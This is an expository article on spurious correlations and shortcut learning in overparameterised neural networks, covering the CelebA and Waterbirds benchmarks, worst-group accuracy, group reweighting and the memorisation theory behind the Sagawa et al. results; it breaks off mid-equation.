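# Spurious correlations and overparameterised neural networks: why models rely on attribute shortcuts and how balancing the data helps

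## Shortcuts, groups and worst-group accuracy

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that holds across most of a model's training examples but does not define the thing the model should recognise. For example, an image classifier learns from labelled pictures. If most of the wolf pictures have snow in the background, snow is a good predictor of "wolf", and the trained classifier may respond to the snow and largely ignore the animal. It will still identify most wolves correctly, but it will probably miss a wolf on a beach.

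The failure has several names because several research communities ran into it separately. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. They also collect cases from medicine. One network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays relied on markers in the images that differed between hospitals. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could guess the diagnosis fairly well from the marker alone. Similar shortcuts occur in text. In a common task, a model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, point out that words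 like "never" appear so often in the contradictory pairs that a model can score well by detecting them.

Developers usually test a model on data they held back from training, but this doesn't reveal the problem. The held-back data comes from the same source and carries the same correlation, so a model that relies on snow scores well there too. To detect the problem before deployment, developers have to score the rare cases separately.

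### The terms

Each training example has an input $x$ (the picture), a *label* $y$ (the right answer) and a *spurious attribute* $a$, which is a property that tends to accompany the label in the training data but doesn't define it. The *core feature* is the part of the input that determines the label. In the running example, a classifier predicts whether the person in a photograph has blond hair. The label is "blond" or "not blond", the core feature is the hair, and the spurious attribute is gender.

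A *group* is the set of all examples that share a label $y$ and a value $a$ of the spurious attribute, written $g = (y, a)$. Two hair labels and two genders make four groups, such as blond men. *Majority groups* are those where the correlation holds, and *minority groups* are the rarer ones where it does not.

*Standard training*, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, picks the model parameters $w$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

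$$\hat{R}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(w; (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the label. Sorting the same sum by group shows where the trouble comes from. If group $g$ has $n_g$ examples and an average loss of $\hat{R}_g(w)$, then

$$\hat{R}(w) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\hat{R}_g(w)$$

so each group counts in proportion to its size. A group with one example in a hundred gets one hundredth of the weight, and a model can do very badly on it at almost no cost to the total.

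*Worst-group error* removes that discount. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, define it as

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}(w) = \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y \mid g}\big[\ell_{0\text{-}1}(w; (x, y))\big]$$

where $\ell_{0\text{-}1}$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In words: work out the percentage of wrong answers in each group, then report the highest. *Worst-group accuracy* is 100% minus this.

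One reason to use worst-group accuracy rather than a blend of all four group accuracies is that the people in the worst group have to live with the model's mistakes. Another is that it limits how far accuracy can fall when the mix of groups changes. Suppose the model is used where group $g$ makes up a share $q_g$ of the cases. Its accuracy there is the average of its group accuracies weighted by $q_g$, and a weighted average can never be lower than its smallest member. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy for every possible mix, provided that the pictures within each group look the same as before. Average test accuracy applies only to the mix in the test data.

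Worst-group accuracy can reveal reliance on a shortcut only if the groups are defined by the relevant attribute. Someone has to suspect that attribute in advance and label it, at least on the test pictures. A model with excellent worst-group accuracy across gender may still rely on another attribute that nobody recorded.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) extends these definitions from images to AI agents trained with reinforcement learning to choose between tools. In training, factual questions came with a particular formatting cue and usually required a web search, while maths questions required a Python interpreter. When the researchers added the cue to a maths question, the agent searched the web.

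A model is *overparameterised* when it is larger than it needs to be to get every training example right. Such a model can fit a rare example in two ways, both of which give the same training accuracy. It can learn the core feature, which will work equally well on new pictures, or it can rely on a peculiarity of the example, such as a detail of lighting or background that no other picture shares. The second way is *memorisation*, a word that Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues use informally for a perfect fit to the training points that does not carry over to new ones.

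### Blond hair in CelebA

CelebA is a public collection of celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no annotations. Sagawa and colleagues used the blond-hair annotation as the label and the male/female annotation as the spurious attribute, and this setup has become a standard test. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) breaks down the 162,770 training images as follows.

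| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |
| Share who are blond | 24.2% | 2.0% |

Gender predicts hair colour much better for men than for women in CelebA, since 98% of the men are not blond but only 24% of the women are blond. This makes the word "minority" a little awkward, because non-blond women go against the association between women and blond hair, yet they are the largest group. In practice the minority group is the blond men, and *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) counts the other three groups as majority groups.

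Gender alone is a poor rule for predicting hair colour. A classifier that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be wrong on 45% of the training images, whereas one that called everybody "not blond" would be wrong on only 15%. Gender is useful in combination with the visible hair, when the light is poor or the hair is sandy. The odds of being blond are about 1 to 3 among the women and about 1 to 48 among the men, so knowing that the person is a man rather than a woman cuts the odds of "blond" by a factor of about 15. Using that information is sensible for a model that aims at the best average score on this mix of people. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) describes how models under standard training come to treat "male" as a sign of "not blond".

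In the extreme case, a model would classify every woman's hair correctly but label every man "not blond". It would be right about all the women (71,629 non-blond and 22,880 blond) and all 66,874 non-blond men, and wrong about all 1,387 blond men. Those mistakes are 0.85% of the 162,770 examples, so the model's average accuracy would be 99.15% and its worst-group accuracy would be zero. Anyone who saw only the average would think the task was nearly solved. Standard training could raise average accuracy by at most 0.85 points by correcting the mistakes on blond men.

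Real networks come close to this. Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a widely used image network already trained on other pictures, and gave it standard training on the hair-colour task. Its average accuracy on the test set was 94.8%, but its worst-group accuracy, on blond men, was 41.1%. According to *Mind the GAP* (2024), the CelebA test set contains 180 blond men, so the network got about 74 of them right and 106 wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin. Blond men make up 0.9% of the test images but account for roughly a tenth of the network's errors.

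The same network correctly classified at least 99.9% of every group in the *training* set, including the blond men, but it misclassified most new blond men. This differs from the failure of the imaginary model, which never fits the blond men at all. It looks a lot like memorisation, as if the network used gender for most cases and memorised the individual exceptions.

The group-by-group results support the idea that gender is doing the damage. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, give test accuracies under standard training for all four groups:

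- non-blond men, 99.3%
- non-blond women, 95.1%
- blond women, 89.1%
- blond men, 47.2%

Among people who are not blond, the model is four points more accurate on men than on women, but among blond people it is 42 points less accurate on men. Leaning towards "not blond" for male faces would produce this pattern. That shortcut does not explain why the model is also less accurate on blond women than on either non-blond group, since it does not work against them. Liu and colleagues suspect the cause is the rarity of the blond label, which applies to only 15% of the training images. CelebA thus has two overlapping imbalances, one between the classes and one between the groups.

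The baseline has held up reasonably well. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, list standard training at 94.9% average and 47.7% worst-group accuracy on the task. The test set has so few blond men that the difference between 41% and 48% is about a dozen photographs, which is one of several reasons for care with CelebA as a test. Tuning can change the figure much more. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues got far better worst-group accuracy from standard training by searching widely over settings and keeping whichever did best on the worst group of a validation set, a separate batch of images for making such choices. That search needs gender labels on the validation images, so the tuned baseline still relies on group information.

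### Waterbirds

Waterbirds, the other dataset that recurs in this literature, is artificial. Sagawa and colleagues built it for their 2019 paper so that they could control the strength of the correlation. They cut birds out of photographs, classed seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all the rest as landbirds, and pasted each bird onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is the kind of bird, and the background is the spurious attribute. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears against the matching background and 5% against the other.

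| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The Waterbirds dataset is far smaller than CelebA, with 4,795 training images, and its smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56. Its shortcut also differs from CelebA's because the background alone predicts the label very well. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images but wrong on every image in both minority groups.

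A ResNet-50 with standard training reached 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% worst-group accuracy. In slides for a talk on the paper, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues reported error rates of 0.4% for landbirds on land and 5% for waterbirds on water, but 21% for landbirds on water and 40% for waterbirds on land.

Average accuracy on Waterbirds depends on how the groups are weighted, because the test set does not share the training set's skew. Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on each background in the test set, because otherwise there would be too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy for that group. They then weighted the four group accuracies by the groups' shares of the *training* set, which gives an average of 97.3%. A plain average over the test images, with the same group errors, would be about 87%. Worst-group accuracy is 60% in both cases.

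Some later papers assign the Waterbirds counts to the wrong groups. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (in their table of group sizes) and *Understanding Domain Generalization* (in its description of the data) both list 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water. The table above follows the dataset's creators, who identify the smallest group as waterbirds on land. *Mind the GAP* assigns the counts the same way.

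## The experiments: larger models, worse results on the rarest group

Making a neural network larger usually improves its average accuracy, even after it can already classify every training example correctly. In 2020 Sagawa and colleagues tested whether it also improves accuracy on the worst group. Standard training gives rare groups so little weight that poor results on them are expected, so the main experiments used a training objective that corrects for group size. The correction worked for small models but largely failed for large ones.

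### The reweighted objective

The correction is a form of reweighting. It divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training data, $\hat{p}_g = n_g/n$, so that examples from rare groups count for more:

$$\hat{R}_{\mathrm{rw}}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat{p}_{g_i}}\,\ell\big(w; (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Each of the $n_g$ examples in group $g$ now has a weight of $n/n_g$. If we sort the sum by group, the group sizes cancel:

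$$\hat{R}_{\mathrm{rw}}(w) = \sum_{g} \hat{R}_g(w)$$

Every group therefore counts equally, regardless of size. In CelebA, each picture of a blond man gets a weight of about 117 and each picture of a non-blond woman about 2.3. In Waterbirds, the weights range from 1.4 for a landbird on land to 86 for a waterbird on land.

With these weights, a model that fails on a small group no longer has a low average error. The imaginary model that misclassified only the blond men had an average error of 0.85%, but its weighted error is 25%, because it misclassifies everyone in one of four equally weighted groups. Survey statisticians use the same method when a sample contains too few people of some kind, and in surveys it generally works.

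Reweighting doesn't add new examples, though. The 1,387 blond men in CelebA now count as much as 40,700 would in a balanced dataset of the same size, but there are still only 1,387 different pictures. The 56 waterbirds on land count as much as 1,200 would. A model with enough capacity to memorise 56 pictures can bring their loss close to zero without learning much about waterbirds, and the loss is still close to zero after it is multiplied by 86.

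### Faces and birds

For the hair-colour task, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet10, a ten-layer relative of the ResNet-50, at widths from 1 to 96. The width scales the number of feature detectors in each layer, so the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width. They trained each network for 50 passes through the training data and averaged its errors over the last ten to smooth out fluctuations.

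At width 1, the network was too small to fit the training set. Its worst-group error was 12.4% in training and 25.6% on the test set. The wide networks made no training errors, but their worst-group test error exceeded 60%, more than twice that of the width-1 network. The ResNet-50 with standard training had a worst-group error of 58.9%. That network was deeper and had been pretrained on other images, so the comparison is loose, but the extra weights don't seem to have helped the wide networks on the worst group.

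The Waterbirds experiment varied model size in a simpler way. Sagawa and colleagues passed every picture through a ResNet-18 already trained on other images, which they left unchanged. They then computed between 1 and 10,000 *random features*, each a weighted sum of the network's outputs, with weights drawn at random and any negative result set to zero. Finally, they fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to these features. Only the regression's coefficients were trained, so the number of random features determined the model's size.

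Worst-group test error was lowest with 90 features, at 26.6%. Among models with enough features to reach zero training error, the lowest was 42.4%. All the models shared the same underlying network, so the larger ones can't have done worse because a deep network learned poorer features in training. Having more freedom to combine the features they were given was enough to raise their error.

The gaps are too large to be explained by small test groups. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) lists 180 blond men in the CelebA test set and 642 test pictures of waterbirds on land. Sampling error is about three points for the blond men and two points for the waterbirds, while the differences between small and large models are at least 34 points for the blond men and about 16 for the waterbirds.

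Average error, by contrast, fell as model size increased on both datasets. A developer who compared models by average test error would therefore choose a large one and miss its higher error on the worst group. The small models wouldn't make good products either. A width-1 ResNet10 is a very weak network, and an error of one in four on the worst group is good only compared with 60%.

### What standard training did

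Sagawa and colleagues ran the same comparisons with standard training, and the worst-group error was high at every model size. The table shows these results beside those from reweighted training. Its last row comes from a simulation described below.

| Worst-group test error | Small model, reweighted | Zero training error, reweighted | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | above 60% | above 50% |
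| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | about 44% |
| Simulated data | 28.5% | about 55% | above 48% |

The best *average* errors under standard training were 4.6%, 4.2% and 9.0%, so these models were doing what their objective asked of them.

In this table, only the small reweighted models avoid poor results on the rarest group. Large reweighted models do roughly as badly as models under standard training, which suggests that size cancels the benefit of reweighting. The experiments don't show that models under standard training pick up a shortcut because they are large, since small models under standard training did badly too.

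This matters because reweighting by group requires a group label on every training example. Developers without these labels will probably use standard training, and these results give no evidence that a smaller model would then do better on the rare groups. For developers who have the labels, the results show that weighting the loss may not be enough.

Several later papers cite these experiments without making clear that larger models did worse under the reweighted objective. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, report that size can harm minority groups but don't mention the reweighting. They then compare the finding with experiments on standard training in which size did no harm, which makes the two look more contradictory than they are. LaBonte and colleagues describe the experiments as using ResNet-18 networks of increasing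 width under "class-imbalanced ERM" on both datasets. The CelebA network was actually a ResNet10, the Waterbirds models were logistic regressions, and the harm appeared under the reweighted objective. Menon, Rawat and Kumar, in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, cite the work for the general point that overparameterised models have high error on subgroups, though under standard training the small models do too.

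The original abstract may have encouraged the looser reading. Sagawa and colleagues open it by saying broadly that they study why overparameterisation "can hurt test error on minority groups", and they mention upweighting only near the end. Their conference slides are clearer because the headline of the main result includes the reweighted objective. Other researchers have kept the reweighting condition. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) state it correctly in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, and when they repeated the standard-training experiments, they also found worst-group errors near 50% at large widths. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) likewise tie the harm to reweighting and call the effect of size under standard training "less understood".

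### A simulation with two controls

Photographs make it hard to find out what causes the effect, because nobody can adjust how visible gender is in a face. Sagawa and colleagues therefore built artificial data in which they could. Each point has a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, both either $+1$ or $-1$, and two blocks of $d = 100$ numbers:

$$x_{\mathrm{core}} \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}\big(y\mathbf{1},\ \sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}} I_d\big), \qquad x_{\mathrm{spu}} \mid a \sim \mathcal{N}\big(a\mathbf{1},\ \sigma^2_{\mathrm{spu}} I_d\big)$$

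Each core number is the label plus random noise, and each spurious number is the attribute plus random noise. There are 3,000 training points, and in 90% of them the attribute matches the label. The noise variance is 100 for the core numbers but only 1 for the spurious ones, so the attribute is much easier to infer than the label.

The attribute is much easier to recover from these numbers than the label. Averaging the 100 core numbers gives the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the sign of that average matches the label about 84% of the time. Averaging the spurious numbers gives the attribute plus noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign practically always matches the attribute. A classifier that used only the core numbers could therefore have an error of about 16% in every group, while one that used only the spurious numbers would have an average error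 of 10% but get every minority point wrong.

The classifier with the lowest possible *average* error uses both the attribute and the core numbers. It follows the attribute unless the core numbers point strongly the other way. With the settings above, its error is about 7% on average and about 54% on the minority groups. A model trained for the best average would therefore misclassify more than half of the minority points even with unlimited data, so we should expect standard training to give poor worst-group results at any model size. The reweighted objective counts all four groups equally, which leaves the attribute with no information about the label. The best classifier then uses only the core numbers and has a 16% error rate in every group.

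Sagawa and colleagues fitted reweighted logistic regressions on random features of this data, as they had done for Waterbirds. Reweighting helped small models, which reached a worst-group error of 28.5%, though this was still above the ideal 16%. As the number of features grew, the error rose to about 55%, almost exactly the minority error of the best classifier for average accuracy. Reweighting therefore seemed to have almost no effect on the large models.

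The first control is the *majority fraction*, the share of training points whose attribute matches their label:

$$p_{\mathrm{maj}} = \frac{n_{\mathrm{maj}}}{n}$$

The higher this fraction, the more accuracy large models lost on the worst group. At 50%, all four groups are the same size, and increasing the model size no longer hurt worst-group accuracy. The attribute is then uncorrelated with the label, and reweighting is identical to standard training because every example has the same weight.

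The second control is the *spurious-core information ratio*, which compares how clearly the data shows the attribute with how clearly it shows the label:

$$r_{s:c} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}}}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{spu}}}$$

With a variance of 100 for the core features and 1 for the spurious features, the ratio is 100. Raising the ratio makes the spurious features less noisy relative to the core ones, and increasing model size did more harm at higher ratios.

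The two controls determine how many training points each strategy gets wrong. Of the 3,000 points, the attribute alone misclassifies the 300 in the minority, while the core numbers alone, even used ideally, misclassify about 480. A model large enough to memorise the exceptions therefore has fewer to memorise if it follows the attribute, and a theorem in the same paper establishes this intuition for a linear model. A small model can't memorise either set of exceptions, so the weights on the 300 minority points push it towards the core numbers.

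To test whether having only 300 minority points was enough to make larger models do worse on the worst group, the researchers kept the groups unequal but replaced the spurious feature with noise. Larger models then no longer did worse on that group. That makes sense because, without a visible attribute, a minority point looks just like a majority point with the same label, so what a model learns from the common points carries over to the rare ones. The harm therefore needs both an imbalance between the groups and a feature that lets the model exploit it.

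How far this explains the results on photographs is less certain. The majority fraction has a fairly direct counterpart in the real datasets. It is 95% in Waterbirds, and blond men make up less than 1% of CelebA's training images, so both datasets are more lopsided than the simulation. The information ratio has no such counterpart, because nobody knows the "noise variance" of gender or hair colour in a picture. It seems plausible that a background filling most of the frame is easier to recognise than the shape of a bird, and that gender is easier to tell from a face than hair colour is in poor light. But this is a guess, and the simulation shows only that these two properties are enough to produce the effect.

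### Penalising large weights

The main experiments used little or no regularisation, meaning they did little to discourage a model from fitting its training data exactly. A common way to discourage it is an L2 penalty, which adds the sum of the squared model weights to the loss, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$:

$$\hat{R}_{\mathrm{rw}}(w) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

Sagawa and colleagues found that a strong penalty reduced the harm from increasing model size. A likely reason is that memorising individual examples takes large parameter values. If the penalty keeps these values small, even a model with many parameters keeps making errors on some minority examples, so their weighting in the loss continues to affect training. A developer has to choose $\lambda$ based on the worst group's error, though, because a different value may give the best average error.

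An L2 penalty can also fail to protect against shortcuts. Bombari and Mondelli analysed linear regression under standard training and measured how strongly the model's output followed an input's spurious feature after they replaced its core feature with an unrelated one. With no penalty and enough data to determine the coefficients, this dependence was zero on average, but adding a penalty created it. They also proved that, at the penalty with the lowest test loss, a slight increase in the penalty would increase the dependence further. Their setting differs from the reweighted classifiers in almost every respect, but the contrast suggests that the penalty helps large reweighted models by limiting memorisation. In a regression where memorisation brings no benefit, the penalty can shift weight from the core feature to a spurious one that is easier to use.

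## Why a model that fits every example prefers the shortcut

A large model can fit the hair-colour data perfectly by recognising blond hair and memorising the photographs in which the hair is hard to make out, or by relying on gender and memorising the blond men. The training data alone doesn't determine which solution the model learns. That also depends on the *inductive bias* of the training procedure, its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others.

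Sagawa and colleagues proposed that this bias favours the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. They proved a version of the claim for a linear model, assuming that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. Other researchers have dropped that assumption and attributed the preference for the shortcut to its simplicity, the loss function or the order in which a model learns its features.

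### A linear model with room to memorise

In the linear model, each example consists of one core number, one spurious number and $N$ numbers of pure noise:

$$x_{\mathrm{core}} \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}}), \qquad x_{\mathrm{spu}} \mid a \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma^2_{\mathrm{spu}}), \qquad x_{\mathrm{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(0, \frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}}{N} I_N\Big)$$

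The label $y$ and the attribute $a$ are again $+1$ or $-1$. The $N$ noise numbers carry no information about either. They represent the peculiarities of a photograph, such as a stray shadow, and a larger $N$ lets the model memorise more. Dividing the variance of each noise number by $N$ keeps the squared length of the noise vector close to $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}$, however large $N$ is.

The classifier has weights $w = [w_{\mathrm{core}}, w_{\mathrm{spu}}, w_{\mathrm{noise}}]$ and predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. With $N = 0$ it has only two weights and can't memorise anything. When $N$ is far larger than the number of examples $n$, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost at right angles. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights then changes the output on that example but hardly affects the output on any other, including new ones.

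This gives memorisation an exact meaning. We can write the noise weights as a sum over the training examples:

$$w_{\mathrm{noise}} = \sum_i \alpha^{(i)} x^{(i)}_{\mathrm{noise}}$$

The classifier memorises example $i$ if the coefficient $\alpha^{(i)}$ is large, specifically if $|\alpha^{(i)}| \geq \gamma^2/\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}$ for some fixed constant $\gamma$.

### From zero training error to the smallest weights

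An example's *margin* is $m = y(w \cdot x)$. It is positive when the classifier is right, and its size reflects the classifier's confidence. Logistic regression uses the loss $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, also known as cross-entropy or log-loss. If a classifier gets every training example right, doubling its weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the weights keep growing as long as training continues.

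The *direction* of the weights does settle down. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method of reducing a loss, converges to the direction of the *maximum-margin classifier*. Among all weight vectors of length 1, this is the one whose smallest margin is largest:

$$\hat{w}^{\mathrm{mm}} = \arg\max_{\lVert w \rVert_2 = 1}\ \min_i\ y^{(i)}\big(w \cdot x^{(i)}\big)$$

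An equivalent description is more useful here. We can rescale any classifier that fits the data until its smallest margin is exactly 1. A classifier with a large smallest margin at length 1 needs little scaling up, so it ends up with short weights. The maximum-margin classifier therefore points in the same direction as the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1:

$$\hat{w}^{\mathrm{minnorm}} = \arg\min_w\ \lVert w \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y^{(i)}\big(w \cdot x^{(i)}\big) \geq 1 \ \text{for all } i$$

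Any weight vector that meets these constraints is a *separator*, and its length is its *norm*. Training picks the separator with the smallest norm.

The group weights do not appear in this description, which explains why reweighting stops working. Each blond man in CelebA has a weight of about 117 in the reweighted loss. The logistic loss at a large margin $m$ is close to $e^{-m}$, and multiplying it by 117 gives $e^{-(m - 4.8)}$, because $\ln 117 \approx 4.8$. The weight therefore has the same effect as subtracting 4.8 from that example's margin. This matters a lot while margins are around 5, but very little once training has pushed them into the hundreds. In the limit, reweighted and standard training arrive at the same classifier.

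This limit requires a linear model, a perfect fit and endless training. The CelebA networks were nonlinear and trained for only 50 passes through the data, so the result is an idealisation for them.

### What memorising an example costs

Because the noise vectors are almost at right angles, their contributions to the squared norm simply add up:

$$\lVert w_{\mathrm{noise}} \rVert_2^2 \approx \sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}} \sum_i \big(\alpha^{(i)}\big)^2$$

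Raising one example's margin by $r$ takes a coefficient of size $r/\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}$, so each example the model memorises adds $r^2/\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}$ to the squared norm.

Consider a separator that uses the spurious feature and gives the core feature no weight. If the spurious feature has very little noise, a spurious weight slightly above 1 gives every majority example the margin it needs. On minority examples the attribute points the wrong way, so their margins start below $-1$, and memorisation has to raise each of them by more than 2. Proposition 1 in the paper bounds the total cost. Under the conditions of the theorem below, there is a separator of this kind with

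$$\lVert w^{\mathrm{use\text{-}spu}} \rVert_2^2 \leq \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}}$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are constants. In the proof, the spurious weight is about 1.31, and memorisation raises each minority margin by about 2.61.

A separator that uses only the core feature works equally well in all groups, but it has to cope with the core feature's noise. When the noise variance is 1, the core number has the wrong sign for 15.9% of the examples in every group. A larger core weight can't correct these examples, because it only makes their margins more negative. The separator has to memorise them all, so its cost grows with the whole dataset. By Proposition 2, every separator that gives the spurious feature no weight satisfies

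$$\lVert w^{\mathrm{use\text{-}core}} \rVert_2^2 \geq \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}}$$

When the minority is a small enough part of the data, the separator based on the shortcut has the smaller norm.

Extending the simulation's count of exceptions to a larger minority illustrates the trade-off. With a core noise variance of 1, the count is how many of 3,000 training examples each feature puts on the wrong side, regardless of margin.

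| Minority share | Left to memorise with the shortcut | Left to memorise with the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 476 |
| 20% | 600 | 476 |

A model that uses the shortcut has fewer examples to memorise than one that uses the core feature when the minority share is 10%, but more when it is 20%. The order reverses at 15.9%.

Margins complicate the count, because a barely correct example still adds to the norm and a badly wrong one adds more than a near miss. The order stays the same, though. With a noiseless shortcut and $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}} = 1$, the smallest squared norm using only the shortcut is about 1,080 at a 10% minority share and 1,920 at 20%. The smallest using only the core feature is about 1,390 in both cases. The core feature therefore needs the smaller norm once the minority share exceeds about 13%.

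### The theorem and its conditions

A separator can also mix the two features, so comparing the extremes doesn't prove which one training will find. Theorem 1 covers every mixture. It requires that

- the majority makes up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, and the minority has at least 100 examples
- the core noise variance is at least 1
- the spurious noise variance is at most $1/(16 \log 100 n_{\mathrm{maj}})$, where $n_{\mathrm{maj}}$ is the number of majority examples
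- $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}$ is at most $n_{\mathrm{maj}}/600^2$
- the number of noise features $N$ exceeds some threshold $N_0$.

Under these conditions, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than guessing. The theorem also shows that a model with no noise features has a worst-group error below 1/4 under the reweighted loss. This second result assumes a majority share of exactly 2,000 in 2,001, a core noise variance of 1 and zero spurious noise, and it applies as the sizes of both groups tend to infinity.

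The first step of the proof for the large model limits how much the classifier can memorise. Its norm can't exceed that of the separator in Proposition 1, which memorises only minority examples. The classifier therefore can't afford to memorise more than 1 in 200 of the majority examples. The second step uses the noise in the core feature. A classifier that relied mainly on the core feature would have to memorise far more of the majority than that, so the spurious weight must be large, and a large spurious weight pushes new minority examples to the wrong side. Up to small error terms,

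$$\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{share of the majority memorised}\big) + \Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}\big) \geq -\frac{2}{\sigma_{\mathrm{core}}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. With the error terms included, the memorised share is at most 0.6%, which corresponds to $-2.51$. If $\sigma_{\mathrm{core}} = 1$, the worst-group error must then sit at 0.51 or higher on the curve, which is an error of about 70%.

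The small model can't fit the data by memorising it, so the group weights still affect which solution it learns. With unlimited data, the minimum of its reweighted loss is at $w = [2/\sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}},\, 0]$, where the spurious weight is zero. Its error is then about 16% in every group, well below the 1/4 in the theorem.

The theorem's conditions are far more extreme than any of the datasets. They imply at least 200,000 majority examples and a minority of 1 in 2,001, whereas about 1 in 117 CelebA training images shows a blond man and 1 in 20 Waterbirds images has a mismatched background. The simulation showed the harm even with a minority of 1 in 10. The theorem is best read as proof that the mechanism can produce the effect, since its thresholds are a poor guide to when the effect begins. Sagawa and colleagues also compared the linear model with the one in their simulation and found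 that the two behaved alike when large but differed when small, because a model with very few random features can't represent the core feature well.

The assumption that the spurious feature is less noisy than the core feature is a bigger limitation, and Sagawa and colleagues acknowledged that it need not hold. They suggested that a classifier based on the core feature might be very accurate but complex, with a large norm, so training might not arrive at it. This matters for their own datasets, because hair largely determines whether the person in a photograph counts as blond, and the bird determines whether the label is waterbird. If the core feature were perfect, a model using it would have no examples to memorise, so counting memorised examples would predict that the model uses the core feature, however small the minority was.

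### Shortcuts when the core feature is perfect

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why models use shortcuts even in tasks that should be easy. They studied only tasks in which the core feature determines the label and keeps the same distribution at test time. They also required the spurious feature to be independent of the core feature given the label, to take only two values in training, $-B$ and $+B$, and to be given to the model as a separate number. Each restriction rules out a more obvious explanation for failure.

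The simplest such task shows how puzzling the failure is. Let the core feature be a single number equal to the label. The examples labelled $+1$ are then $(1, B)$ in the majority and $(1, -B)$ in the minority, and the smallest-norm separator has to satisfy

$$w_{\mathrm{core}} + B\,w_{\mathrm{spu}} \geq 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_{\mathrm{core}} - B\,w_{\mathrm{spu}} \geq 1$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $w_{\mathrm{core}} \geq 1$, so the shortest solution is $w = (1, 0)$, which doesn't use the shortcut. A single minority example is enough to produce this result, even with a million majority examples.

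Nagarajan and colleagues identified two ways real training departs from this picture. They call the first *geometric skew*. A real core feature, such as the shape of a handwritten digit, is spread over many numbers, and a classifier generally needs a larger norm to separate many examples with it than to separate a few. The classifier can therefore keep its norm smaller by using the spurious feature for the majority and the core feature only for the small minority. This is close to the memorisation account, except that the classifier fits the minority with real features of the digits instead of noise.

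One experiment tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, with one extra number added to each image as a spurious feature. As the correlation between that number and the label rose from none to perfect in the training data, a maximum-margin classifier became steadily less accurate on test images with the correlation reversed.

Their *statistical skew* comes from stopping gradient descent before it reaches its limit. In the two-number task above, suppose the weights start at zero and a fraction $p$ of the examples is in the majority. The first step moves the weights in the direction $(1, (2p-1)B)$. With $p = 0.9$ and $B = 1$, the spurious weight is 80% as large as the core weight after one step. The ratio falls slowly towards zero as training continues, but any real training run stops before it gets there.

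For linear classifiers on these easy tasks, the researchers also proved the converse, that the classifier doesn't rely on the spurious feature when neither skew is present. They have no such proof for deep networks, but they ran experiments on modified MNIST images and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

### The part played by the loss function

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, also studied a perfect core feature, and they blamed the preference for large margins itself. Their examples have the form

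$$x = [\,B a,\ y,\ \delta\,]$$

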